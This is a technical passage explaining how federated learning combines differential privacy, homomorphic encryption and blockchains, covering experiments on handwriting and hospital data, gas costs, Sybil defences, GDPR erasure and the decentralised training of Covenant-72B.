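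Rounding before adding noise can make an update longer, which raises its sensitivity. For example, if an update of length 1 has a million parameters and one integer step represents 0.001, rounding to the nearest step moves each parameter by up to 0.0005. This can increase the length by up to √1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, so the clients would need 50% more noise for the same guarantee. With steps of 0.0001, they would need only 5% more.

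Rounding to the nearest step also erases every change smaller than half a step. Clients can instead round at random, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. They repeat the rounding if the norm of the rounded update is too large.

The sum also wraps round at t. Wrapping does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because reducing each message modulo t before adding gives the same result as reducing the total once, and reducing the total is post-processing. But wrapping can ruin the accuracy. If the numbers run from −500 to 499, a noisy total of 505 becomes −495.

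The clients therefore need enough bits for the largest likely total. In the example with 100 clients, suppose the exact totals lie between −200 and 200. Allowing for six standard deviations of noise on either side widens the range to −260 to 260, which needs 10 bits. Halving the step size or doubling this range adds one bit. Kairouz and colleagues essentially matched the accuracy of noise from a trusted server with fewer than 16 bits per value.

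### A test with 3,596 writers

Grivet Sébert and colleagues found a way to add ordinary Gaussian noise before rounding and keep its privacy guarantee. Each client replaces its noisy value with a random Poisson count whose mean is the value's distance above a fixed lower limit, measured in integer steps. The distribution of a sum of independent Poisson counts depends only on the sum of their means. Two clients with values of 0.4 and 0.4 therefore produce totals with the same distribution as two clients with 0.7 and 0.1, so this rounding counts as post-processing of the noisy sum.

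The method needs a lower limit on the noise, which a true Gaussian does not have. The researchers use the limit of their random-number software, which cannot produce a value more than 15.81 standard deviations below the mean. The proof treats the software's output as perfectly Gaussian, but the difference hardly matters, because a true Gaussian would produce a value below that limit with a probability of less than 10⁻⁵⁰.

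The researchers tested the method on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. Each of the 3,596 writers was a client, and 1,000 of them took part in each round. The network had 486,654 parameters. The clients clipped their updates to a length of 1 and together added noise with a standard deviation of 6. The table shows how accuracy fell as the researchers made successive changes.

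| Change, in addition to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no differential privacy) | 84.6% |
| 100 rounds instead of 200 | 83.6% |
| More writers, with 1,000 in each round | 81.0% |
| The same weight for every writer | 80.2% |
| Clipping | 79.3% |
| Poisson rounding | 79.0% |
| Wrap-around | 79.1% |
| Noise | 76.8% |

The noise reduced accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, and the preparations for it reduced accuracy by about 5.5. Rounding and wrap-around had almost no effect as long as t had at least 26 bits. With fewer bits, the network learned nothing. The failure is sudden because the lower limit on the values shifts them all upwards, so the totals run to tens of millions and all wrap round at about the same point.

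The guarantee for a writer's entire data is ε = 5.31 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which relies on the random selection of writers in each round. The guarantee would be weaker against an attacker who knew which rounds a writer had joined, with an ε of about 8.5 for a writer who joined 28 rounds, the average. The aggregator knows which rounds each writer joined because it selects them, so the ε of 5.31 holds only if the aggregator neither sees a decrypted model nor shares its list with someone who does.

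Each client needed 0.85 seconds to encrypt its update with BFV and 0.3 seconds to decrypt the result. Adding 1,000 encrypted updates took 26 seconds in a round of about 12 minutes. Encryption added 3.6% to the training time, not counting communication. All the clients shared one key, so a single colluding client could have exposed every update. A follow-up paper, *Combining homomorphic encryption and differential privacy in federated learning* (Grivet Sebert, Checri et al., 2023), puts the extra computation at 0.2% to 1.1%, depending on whether the clients share a key or use threshold encryption.

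### Can the error in CKKS replace the noise?

CKKS leaves a small random error in every decrypted result, so clients may not need to add any noise. In their 2024 paper, Morona-Mínguez and colleagues counted this error as an advantage of CKKS over exact schemes. They pointed out that when the aggregator only averages the clients' updates, the error does not depend on those updates.

In longer computations, the encryption noise depends on the messages because multiplication makes it grow with them, so the size of the noise reveals information. Ogilvie (2023), in *Differential Privacy for Free?*, calls this dependence a critical barrier and derives guarantees that account for it. For ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, she obtained ε ≈ 2 after 50 training steps.

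Averaging avoids that problem, but the error is far too small to serve as privacy noise. With a scaling factor of 2⁴⁰, the errors of ten hospitals add up to less than 0.000002. For updates clipped to a length of 1, a guarantee of ε = 0.93 in a single round requires noise with a standard deviation of 4, which is at least two million times as large. The hospitals could make the error larger relative to the data by choosing a smaller scaling factor, but the model would then lose as much accuracy as it does with deliberate noise of the same size.

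The error also has to stay hidden, because it can be used to recover the secret key. Clients in a threshold scheme therefore already add smudging noise when they decrypt. In principle, they could choose the scaling factor so that this noise is also large enough for differential privacy. They would have to count every decryption against the privacy budget. The clients would again divide deliberate noise among themselves, but add it at a later stage.

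### Noise only in the released model

Adding noise in every round disturbs the training, because each round starts from the noisy result of the last one. Yıldırım and colleagues avoid this by keeping the exact model encrypted throughout and adding noise only to the copies they decrypt.

In the experiments, 100 FEMNIST writers trained a network for 500 rounds, with five writers in each round. In the baseline, which used no encryption, each of the five added noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of its local model, and training continued from the noisy average. In the encrypted versions, the aggregator added as much noise as the baseline's average contained, but only to a copy of the average, so training continued from the average without noise. The table gives the loss on test data and the estimated ε after 500 rounds.

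| σ | Where the noise goes | Test loss | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Into the training, every round | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Into a copy released after every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| 0.02 | Into the final copy only | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Into the training, every round | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Into the final copy only | 1.09 | 4.32 |

At the higher noise level, releasing only the final copy more than halved the loss and also gave a lower estimated ε.

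The ε improves because the attacker sees less. The researchers assume all the other clients collude against one writer. In the baseline, the colluders know their own models and noise, so they can isolate the writer's noisy model in each of the roughly 25 rounds she joins. In the encrypted version, they see only the noisy average. Her model makes up a fifth of that average, and scaling it back to full size raises the noise to √5, or about 2.2, times σ.

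Part of this advantage comes from the aggregator's honesty, not the encryption. The aggregator knows the noise it adds, so if it also colludes, the attackers can remove all of that noise. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore propose that all 100 clients send encrypted noise, including those not in the current round. If only the five current participants did so, the colluders could remove all the noise from a round that the writer sat out, although the model would still reflect her data from earlier rounds. When everyone sends noise, the colluders can remove all but her own share, which is only 0.22σ. This gives her a tenth of the protection she has with an honest aggregator, and the estimates in the table do not cover this case.

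### What the estimated ε means

The researchers estimated the values of ε by attacking the released models. For each test, they chose two possible datasets for the target writer and trained 100 models with each. The attacker measured how well the models predicted the first dataset and guessed which of the two the writer had used. The 20 tests required 4,000 training runs. The researchers used a statistical method to convert the attacker's error rates into a range of plausible values for ε, and the table gives the average of that range.

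The range accounts for chance in the number of correct guesses but, like any audit, cannot rule out a better attack. The researchers leave out the first 100 rounds because their attack gave unreliable estimates for them. The attack might also be weaker against one version than another, which would distort the comparison.

Proving the privacy guarantee would require a limit on how far one writer's data can move the final model, and Yıldırım and colleagues describe no clipping that would impose one. With σ = 0.07, the released copy has noise of about 0.031 on each parameter. Noise of that size guarantees ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ only if replacing one writer's data moves the model, taken as a single vector of 870,000 parameters, by a distance of at most 0.031. Nothing in the 500 rounds of training ensures this. The same difficulty led Abadi and colleagues to clip gradients at every step instead of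 adding noise at the end. Clipping an encrypted gradient would require a comparison and a division, which CKKS can only approximate with polynomials.

The training in these experiments was not encrypted either, since a single encrypted run can take days. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced the network's non-linear functions with approximations suitable for CKKS and added artificial encryption errors. The loss was slightly higher at first, but the difference became negligible later in training.

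### Heart disease in four Swedish regions

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease*, compared noise and encryption, applied separately, on the records of 660,427 people. They tested two models, a logistic regression (a simple linear model) with 11 parameters and a neural network with 66. Both used ten facts about each person, such as age, diabetes and medication, to predict a heart attack or heart failure within four years. Four clients each held one region's records and trained over the public internet, two of them on rented cloud machines.

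As before, an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training method | Logistic regression: AUC | Time | Neural network: AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records in one place | 0.670 | 2.5 seconds | 0.672 | 7.1 seconds |
| Federated, no extra protection | 0.663 | 20 minutes | 0.680 | 10.5 hours |
| Federated with noise | 0.623 | 19 minutes | 0.657 | 17.4 hours |
| Federated with CKKS | 0.664 | 19 minutes | 0.686 | 17.7 hours |

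Encryption left the predictions essentially unchanged. With noise, the neural network identified 7.9% of future patients, down from 18.4%. Logistic regression identified 1.8%, down from 20.4%, although it also raised fewer false alarms. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider encryption the more practical choice for this task.

Encryption does not protect the finished model, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. A model with 11 parameters probably reveals little about any one of 660,427 people, but the study did not test this.

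The experiment probably also overstates how much protecting an individual patient reduces accuracy. Each client clipped its region's whole update and added noise to it, so the noise had to obscure the contribution of up to 418,000 people at once. Even so, the privacy guarantee is unclear, because the researchers applied the mechanism in each of 250 rounds, with ε set to 1 for the neural network and 10,000 for logistic regression, but gave no total.

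The running times are a poor measure of how much encryption slows training. Encrypting and decrypting the neural network's update took 0.02 seconds per round, or five seconds over the whole training, and the encrypted update was only 5.4 MB. Neither accounts for an additional seven hours. The version with noise took almost as long, although drawing 66 random numbers takes no noticeable time, so the delay probably arose elsewhere in the system. The reported size of the encrypted update for logistic regression, 1.8 KB, is also puzzling, because a single ciphertext with the study's settings should be about 200 KB.

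### Alternating between noise and encryption

If noise reduces accuracy and encryption increases traffic, clients might use each only part of the time. Wang, Chiasserini and Schiller (2026) tested this in *Balancing Privacy–Quality–Efficiency in Federated Learning through Round-Based Interleaving of Protection Techniques*, with three clients and a small image network of 83,126 parameters. In some rounds the clients train with DP-SGD and send their models unencrypted. In the others they train without noise and encrypt the most sensitive parameters or, at the strongest settings, all of them.

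The researchers judged privacy by four attacks that reconstruct training images, and looked for settings at which fewer than 0.5% of attempts succeeded. With the strongest noise they tested, alternating gave the best balance. Its accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was about 54%, compared with 56% for the best configuration on the same division of the data. Each client sent about 100 MB in total, while the configurations with the most traffic needed about 400 MB. With moderate noise, DP-SGD alone worked better because it stopped the attacks with at most 20 MB of traffic, though training took longer. With very weak noise, only encryption helped. The encrypted versions finished in around 35 rounds and 5,000 seconds on four processor cores, with up to 250 MB of traffic.

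Stopping these attacks requires much less noise than a useful guarantee does. The table gives the total ε for training with DP-SGD alone.

| Noise multiplier | Total ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 1,090 |
| 0.1 | 14,700 |

A noise multiplier of 0.1 was generally enough to stop all four attacks, but the resulting ε of 14,700 gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so a better attack might succeed.

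Alternating between noise and encryption does not preserve the guarantees in the table. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no formal framework combines the two into one guarantee, and they calculated ε for the noise alone. The final model retains what it learned in the rounds without noise, so it has no differential privacy guarantee.

The aggregator can also learn about the encrypted rounds. After such a round, the clients decrypt the exact model, train it further with DP-SGD and send their results unencrypted. Each result differs from the exact model by only one round of noisy changes, so it gives the aggregator a close approximation of the model that the encryption had hidden. Averaging the three clients' results improves the approximation. The aggregator can then subtract the last model it saw before the encrypted round to estimate the clients' combined update, but not their individual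 updates.

Using both protections in every round avoids this leak. Wang and colleagues tested this as a baseline and found that it lost accuracy and needed more traffic. In their baseline, each client added enough noise to protect itself alone, which is necessary for any parameters sent unencrypted. If clients encrypt everything and trust one another not to collude, each client can add just a share of the noise. This reduces the noise in the sum by a factor of 1.7 for three clients and 32 for 1,000 clients, as in the handwriting experiment.

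## What a blockchain does in a training round

Even when encryption hides every update and noise protects the sum, the aggregator decides which updates to count. It could falsely report that hospital C's update never arrived, or send one hospital a different model than it sends the others. A blockchain gives the hospitals a record that the aggregator cannot edit.

### Blocks and consensus

A blockchain is a list of signed messages, called transactions. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of it. A transaction might record the hash, or fingerprint, of hospital A's update for round 12. The nodes group transactions into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. If someone alters A's entry in block 50, the hash of block 50 no longer matches the one stored in block 51. Correcting block 51 changes its hash too, so the forger has to rewrite every later block. Anyone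 with an older copy can still see the difference.

Linked hashes only make changes visible, so the nodes also need a consensus protocol, a procedure for agreeing on the next block when some of them are offline or dishonest. In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, nodes compete to solve a puzzle that takes a huge number of guesses, and the winner adds the next block. In proof of stake, which Ethereum uses, the protocol picks the next node at random, with better odds for those that have deposited more money. Two nodes sometimes add different blocks at the same time. Bitcoin's nodes then continue with the chain that took the most work, so a transaction is safe only after several more blocks follow it.

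Organisations that know one another can vote instead. Suppose ten hospitals each run a node and a block needs seven signatures. Any two groups of seven share at least four hospitals. If at most three hospitals are dishonest, at least one of those four is honest and would refuse to sign two conflicting blocks, so both cannot pass. The seven honest hospitals can also carry on if the other three stop responding. Tolerating f dishonest members this way takes at least 3f + 1 members, so the three hospitals in the earlier examples could not tolerate even one.

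Some researchers want the work done for consensus to be useful. *Federated Learning over Blockchain-Enabled Cloud Infrastructure* (Garg, Sagtani and Hiran, 2026) describes "proof of federated learning", which replaces the puzzle with model training, and "proof of quality", which lets the participant with the most accurate model on a shared test set combine the updates. Anyone can check a puzzle solution with a single hash, but checking a model's accuracy takes more computation and requires a readable model. A model with a hidden backdoor can also still score well.

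### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. When a transaction calls one of its functions, every node runs the same code on the same inputs and gets the same result. If a condition fails, the contract cancels the transaction.

A contract for federated learning could store a list of members, the current round number and a deadline. When a hospital submits a fingerprint, the contract checks that the sender is on the list, has not already submitted one in this round and has met the deadline. No operator can quietly make an exception unless the contract's code gives someone that power.

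Because every node repeats the computation, every node can see the contract's data. A contract therefore cannot keep a decryption key secret. It also cannot read data from outside the blockchain, so it depends on services called oracles to supply random numbers, prices or test scores. If an oracle supplies a false score, the contract will act on it.

### Permissioned and permissionless ledgers

| | Permissionless | Permissioned |
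|---|---|---|
| Who may run a node | Anyone | Approved members |
| How nodes agree | Proof of work or proof of stake | Usually a vote |
| Who can read the entries | Usually anyone | Often only members |
| Who pays | The sender of each transaction | The members, who run the servers |
| Examples | Bitcoin, Ethereum | Hyperledger Fabric |

If enough members of a permissioned ledger act together, they can rewrite the record. If one company runs all the nodes, the ledger offers little more than that company's own database. A consortium therefore benefits from a permissioned ledger only if its members run their own nodes and have different interests.

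The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommends permissioned ledgers because they make it clearer who is responsible for the data (*Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, 2026). Under these guidelines, an organisation that chooses another kind should document its reasons and consider whether it needs a blockchain at all. Some respondents to the public consultation objected to this preference, but the EDPB (2026) kept it.

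### One round, step by step

The steps below combine two designs. *Democratizing Federated Learning with Blockchain and Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a concept for paying clients. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes a working prototype for hospitals.

1. **Register.** Each client registers a public key with the contract. The contract may demand a deposit or accept only approved members.
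2. **Fetch the model.** The client downloads the current model from ordinary storage and checks it against the hash on the ledger.
3. **Train.** The client computes its update on its own computer.
4. **Store the update.** The client sends the update to the aggregator, or puts it on a file-sharing network such as IPFS, where a file's address comes from its hash.
5. **Post the hash.** The client signs a transaction that contains the update's hash.
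6. **Aggregate.** The aggregator reads the hashes that the contract accepted, discards any update that does not match its hash, and averages the rest.
7. **Post the result.** The aggregator puts the new model's hash on the ledger.
8. **Settle.** The contract pays the clients or keeps the deposits of those who broke the rules.

Step 2 makes it harder for an aggregator to send one client altered parameters that would make that client's update more revealing, because all the clients can see that they received the same model. The aggregator could still send a harmful model to everyone. In step 4, clients have to encrypt any updates they store on a public network, because anyone who has a file's address can download it.

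If clients earn money for their answers, a lazy one could wait for the others' answers and copy them. Witt and colleagues prevent this by splitting step 5 in two. Each client first posts a hash of its answer combined with a random number, called a salt. Once enough clients have posted their hashes, they reveal their answers and salts, and the contract checks these against the hashes. The salt stops clients from finding one another's answers by hashing every possible label.

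A contract can detect a missed deadline by itself, but not how much an update improved the model. Thorough measures of each client's contribution require far too much computation for a blockchain. Witt and colleagues suggest comparing the answers of randomly paired clients instead, but they have not built the system, and they leave open who should combine the updates. They cite a 2022 review that found no blockchain-based federated learning system ready for production, but open networks have since trained models as large as Covenant-72B.

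### BlockFL

BlockFL, an early design that Hyesung Kim and colleagues published in a journal in 2020, needs no aggregator. Each phone sends its update to a nearby node, called a miner. The miners exchange the updates, check them and compete in proof of work. The winner adds a block that contains all the updates. Each phone then downloads the block and calculates the new model itself.

The phones earn rewards in proportion to the number of records they train on. The miners check for exaggeration by comparing the number a phone reports with the time it took to compute its update. A phone could defeat this check by waiting before it submits the update, unless trusted hardware measures the computation time.

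BlockFL removes the aggregator's power to leave out an update, but it makes privacy worse because every miner and every phone receives all the individual updates and could attempt gradient inversion. Storing complete updates in blocks also limits the design to small models.

### Why the model stays off the chain

Ethereum measures storage and computation in units called gas. Contracts keep data in 32-byte slots, and filling a new slot takes about 20,000 gas. A 256-bit hash of a file fits into one slot, whatever the file's size.

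| Data | Slots | Gas for storage |
|---|---|---|
| One hash | 1 | 20,000 |
| Model with 4,225 parameters | 529 | 10.6 million |
| Update with 10 million parameters (40 MB) | 1.25 million | 25 billion |
| The same update encrypted with CKKS (150 MB) | 4.7 million | 94 billion |

Ethereum limits the gas in each block. At 60 million gas, the limit reached in November 2025, the 40 MB update would fill 417 blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so one client's update for one round would use all of the network's capacity for 83 minutes. At 20 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether, the update would cost $1.5 million.

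An upgrade called Glamsterdam will raise the limit but make storage more expensive. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) gives a target of about 200 million gas per block. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), the stored data has grown considerably since the last price change in 2021, and higher limits speed up this growth. A code library documented on docs.rs lists a price of 1,530 gas per byte and counts a new slot as 64 bytes, which comes to 97,920 gas per slot. The 40 MB update would then need 122 billion gas. Even if storage could use the full 200 million, the update would fill more than 600 blocks. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the upgrade has been running on one public test network since October and will reach another on 15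 December. The main network will follow later.

Posting only hashes is affordable on some ledgers. In the prototype from Tertulino and colleagues, posting one hash took 46,873 gas. That is more than the price of one slot, partly because every transaction has a basic fee and partly because the prototype stores the hash as text, which doubles its length. The table gives their estimates for a round with ten hospitals, again with ether at $3,000.

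| Ledger | Price of gas | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 20 gwei | $28 |
| Ethereum with Glamsterdam prices | 20 gwei | $37 |
| Ethereum | 1 gwei | $1.41 |
| Arbitrum | 0.1 gwei | $0.14 |

Arbitrum is a rollup, a separate network that executes transactions itself and posts compressed data to Ethereum. The estimate for Arbitrum leaves out the fee for posting that data. On test networks, a transaction took a median of 1.2 seconds on Arbitrum and 10.6 seconds on Ethereum. The Ethereum delay is about twice as long as a hospital needed to train the prototype's tiny model, but it would hardly matter for a model that takes an hour per round.

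A permissioned ledger has no gas fees, but its members would still have to store every update. With ten hospitals, 100 rounds and 40 MB per update, each node would accumulate 40 GB, or 150 GB if the updates were encrypted. If a smart contract calculated the average, every node would also have to repeat the calculation.

### One attacker with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. John Douceur described the problem in 2002 for file-sharing and similar networks. It is especially serious in federated learning because an average gives every participant some weight. An attacker who opens 15 accounts alongside ten honest hospitals controls 60% of the participants.

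Proof of stake limits an attacker's influence over the blocks by tying it to the size of their deposit. But the training average gives every account equal weight, so the attacker can still gain influence over it by opening more accounts. Requiring a deposit for each account makes this attack more expensive, but an attacker with enough money can still carry it out.

Tertulino and colleagues tested a different defence, which ties each account to a licensed hospital. A licensing board checks the hospital's documents and signs a digital credential containing the hospital's public address, the date of issue and an expiry date. The contract verifies the board's signature before it accepts any hashes from that address. If the board revokes a credential, the contract records the time and rejects credentials issued earlier, so nobody can reuse the revoked one.

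The researchers divided 546,028 hospital admissions from a US database among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. From round 10, fake hospitals joined the training. In one attack, they trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so that patients who died appeared to have survived. The table gives the AUC after 50 rounds. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower value means the model tends to rank survivors as more at risk than patients who died.

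| Defence | 5 fake hospitals | 10 fake hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| None (weighted average) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credentials, then weighted average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median ignores extreme values, but it fails once half of the participants are fake. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to one another. It worked here because the fake hospitals all pursued the same goal. In another test, five fake hospitals sent random numbers and each added its own noise. Their updates were then less alike than those of the honest hospitals, so FoolsGold gave all the weight to the fake hospitals and the AUC fell to 0.464.

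When it required credentials, the contract rejected all 15,785 hashes that fake hospitals submitted during training. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the design and does not measure the quality of the updates the contract accepts. The average AUC fell to 0.746 when the largest genuine hospital reversed the outcomes in its own data, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Taking the median of the accepted updates kept the average AUC at 0.893 or above in both cases, but the aggregator has to see each update to calculate a median.

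The board could also issue ordinary digital certificates for the aggregator to check. Tertulino and colleagues point out that this would keep out the same fake hospitals with negligible overhead, and they consider it the better choice when everyone trusts a single operator. The ledger's advantage is that all members can see which hospitals the contract admitted and which hashes it accepted. With either method, a corrupt or careless board could still approve hospitals that don't exist.

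### What an entry proves

| The ledger establishes | It leaves open |
|---|---|
| Someone with hospital A's secret key signed this hash | Whether that was the hospital or a thief |
| The hash reached the ledger before the deadline | When the training took place, or whether it did |
| A file that matches the hash has not changed since | Whether anyone still has the file |
| The contract accepted ten hashes in this round | Whether the aggregator used all ten updates |

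A hospital could invent its records, or skip training and post the hash of random numbers, and the ledger entry would look the same as an honest one. Ruling this out requires other methods, such as proofs of correct training. The ledger is still useful in a dispute. If the new model contains a backdoor, hospital A cannot claim that it submitted a different, harmless update, because that update would not match the recorded hash.

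Members who have all the updates can check the aggregator by repeating the calculation. They need to agree on the order of the additions, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so a different order can change the last digits and therefore the hash. Sums of encrypted updates do not have this problem, because ciphertexts consist of integers. Any hospital can add the ciphertexts, compare the hash of its result with the aggregator's, and refuse to help decrypt if they differ. This prevents the aggregator from leaving out hospital C or passing off A's ciphertext as the sum. But each hospital that checks must download all the ciphertexts, which come to 1.5 GB per round for ten hospitals at 150 MB each.

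### Permanent records and privacy

The ledger can still reveal private information when updates are kept off the chain, because each entry shows which key took part in which round. If a hospital joins a project on a rare disease, its entries suggest that it treats patients with that disease. If a key belongs to one person's phone, its entries may show when the phone was charging overnight.

A public list of participants also weakens any differential privacy guarantee that relies on choosing participants secretly and at random, as the guarantee in the handwriting experiment by Grivet Sébert and colleagues does. DP-FTRL avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't rely on secret random selection.

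A hash can also leak information. If someone suspects that a client trained on certain records, they could repeat the training and compare the hashes, provided they knew every random choice involved. Noise that the clients add to the sum later does not protect the hash of an exact update. A salt prevents the comparison as long as it stays secret.

Putting encrypted updates on a ledger is riskier, because anyone with a copy can wait for a better attack. The outlook for an encryption scheme can change suddenly, as the new quantum algorithm for structured lattices shows. With ordinary storage, the hospitals could delete old ciphertexts or re-encrypt them with a stronger scheme, but on a ledger they would have to persuade every node to do so and could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

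### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have their personal data erased. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted the final version of its blockchain guidelines on 7 July 2026. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports very few changes from the 2025 draft.

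Under the guidelines, technical impossibility is not an excuse, and an organisation that has made no provision for erasure may have to delete the whole blockchain. The EDPB therefore advises against putting personal data on a ledger, and warns that personal data is still personal data when it is encrypted or hashed. A public key can also be personal data if it belongs to an identifiable person. This is more of a concern for phones than for hospitals, because a hospital's key identifies an organisation.

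If an organisation needs an entry about a person, it should keep the data elsewhere and put only a proof of the data's existence on the ledger. The form of the entry determines what remains after the organisation deletes the data.

| Entry on the ledger | After the organisation deletes everything else |
|---|---|
| Readable data | Anyone can still read it |
| Encrypted data | Unreadable until someone breaks the encryption or finds a copy of the key |
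| Salted hash | Nobody can link it to the data, unless the salt has leaked or the hash function fails |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | It reveals nothing about the data, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power |

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. In a small example of the Pedersen scheme, a client commits to a number m from 0 to 4 by choosing a secret random r from the same range and publishing the remainder of 3^m · 4^r after division by 11. For m = 2 and r = 1, the result is 36 mod 11 = 3. But m = 0 with r = 4 also gives 3, as does m = 4 with r = 3, and the other two values of m each have a matching r, so the published 3 gives no information about m. With realistically large numbers, the client cannot find a second matching pair, so it cannot later claim to have committed to a different number. A quantum computer could find a second pair and let the client cheat,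 but it could not recover m from the commitment.

Deleting the salt or the random number also prevents anyone from checking later which update hospital A submitted, so a hospital that had poisoned the model could use a patient's erasure request to hide it. The consortium has to decide in advance how long to keep these values. Deletion also leaves the model unchanged, so the model may still contain traces of the patient's data, and it doesn't remove copies of the update that other members have kept.

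Using nodes outside the EU may also involve international transfers of personal data, so the EDPB suggests that their operators sign standard contractual clauses before they join. If a smart contract automatically makes a significant decision about a person, such as keeping a phone owner's deposit, that person may have a right to human review even after the contract has run.

### Recording the privacy budget

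A ledger could also record how much of a privacy budget the hospitals have used. This matters when separate projects train on the same patients' data, because the people running each project may know only about their own releases.

Suppose hospital A uses zero-concentrated differential privacy, in which ρ values add up, and sets a budget of ρ = 1 for its patients. A heart disease project uses 0.6. When a diabetes project requests 0.5, the contract rejects the request because the total would be 1.1. Contracts calculate with whole numbers, so this one would store the amounts as 600 and 500 thousandths. Without the shared record, the two projects might have reported 0.6 and 0.5 separately, and neither figure would have described the combined risk to a patient whose data was used in both.

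The contract must track privacy loss separately for each group of patients. If three hospitals treat entirely different people, a training round with a privacy loss of 0.1 at each hospital adds 0.1 to each patient's total, not 0.3. If a patient visits two of the hospitals, her losses add up, but the contract cannot detect this without information that links her records. A hospital could also register the same patients again as a new dataset and get a new privacy budget.

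An entry of 0.6 shows what the project reported, but it does not prove that the clients clipped their updates or added the right amount of noise. The clients could publish their noise for inspection, but then anyone could subtract it. The ledger also cannot show that the list is complete, since a hospital can publish exact statistics elsewhere without recording them. The entries may also reveal something about the data, because if a project stops early when its model has learned enough, the privacy budget it used depends on the data.

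With threshold decryption, the hospitals could enforce the privacy budget as well as record its use. They could set their software to help decrypt a sum only after the contract has approved the deduction from the budget. As long as enough hospitals followed this rule, a project could not read an encrypted result without using some of the budget. The hospitals would still need another way to check that the sum contained the noise.

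## Open networks that train models and pay contributors

An open network has to attract strangers to provide computers and pay them only for useful work, whereas a consortium of hospitals can agree in advance who provides them. Since 2025, several open networks have trained language models with billions of parameters. Their participants contribute computing power, not private data, so these projects test only some of what a federated project needs.

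### How Bittensor pays

Bittensor is a blockchain with its own currency, TAO. It hosts separate markets called subnets, each of which pays for one kind of work, such as training a model or storing files. Contributors, called miners, do the work, and validators score it. According to Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41% of a subnet's new tokens go to the contributors, 41% to the validators and 18% to the subnet's creator.

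Validators lock up TAO as a stake, and a larger stake gives them more influence. The blockchain takes the stake-weighted median of their scores and reduces scores that are too far from it. A validator with 60% of the stake therefore sets the median alone. Validators whose scores differ from the median earn less. This discourages false scores while honest validators hold most of the stake, but it also gives an honest validator who disagrees a reason to follow the majority.

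### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters trained through a Bittensor subnet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call its training the largest collaborative run over the internet so far. Participants could join and leave without approval, and together they processed about 1.1 trillion tokens.

Anyone could take part, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors, which would cost $768 a day to rent at $4 an hour each. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, and 16.9 on average. Participants used at least 70 different account numbers over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as the minimum number of participants, because accounts can change hands. But one party can hold several accounts, so the number of independent participants is unknown.

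Each participant trained for 30 steps before sending an update. Uncompressed, an update of 72 billion 32-bit numbers would take up 288 GB. They reduced this by dividing the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sending only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change needed 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took up 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 131,072. This made the update 146 times smaller, or about 2 GB. Participants kept most of what they left out and added it to their next update, so small changes that persisted were eventually sent.

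A round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the processors were busy about 94.5% of the time. The paper gives the connection limits as 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. "Mb" normally means megabits, and at 500 megabits per second, downloading 19 other updates of 2 GB each would take about ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds fits 500 megabytes per second much better, a speed few homes have.

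The table compares the model with two others that their developers trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Harder school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
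| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches models of its size, including LLaMA-2, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the comparison is little evidence of how the method would perform against current models. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, tokenisers and training recipes. The last stage of Covenant-72B's training used a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped on some tests. The comparison does show that a large model can reach roughly similar performance despite slow connections and changing participants during training.

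### How Gauntlet scores an update

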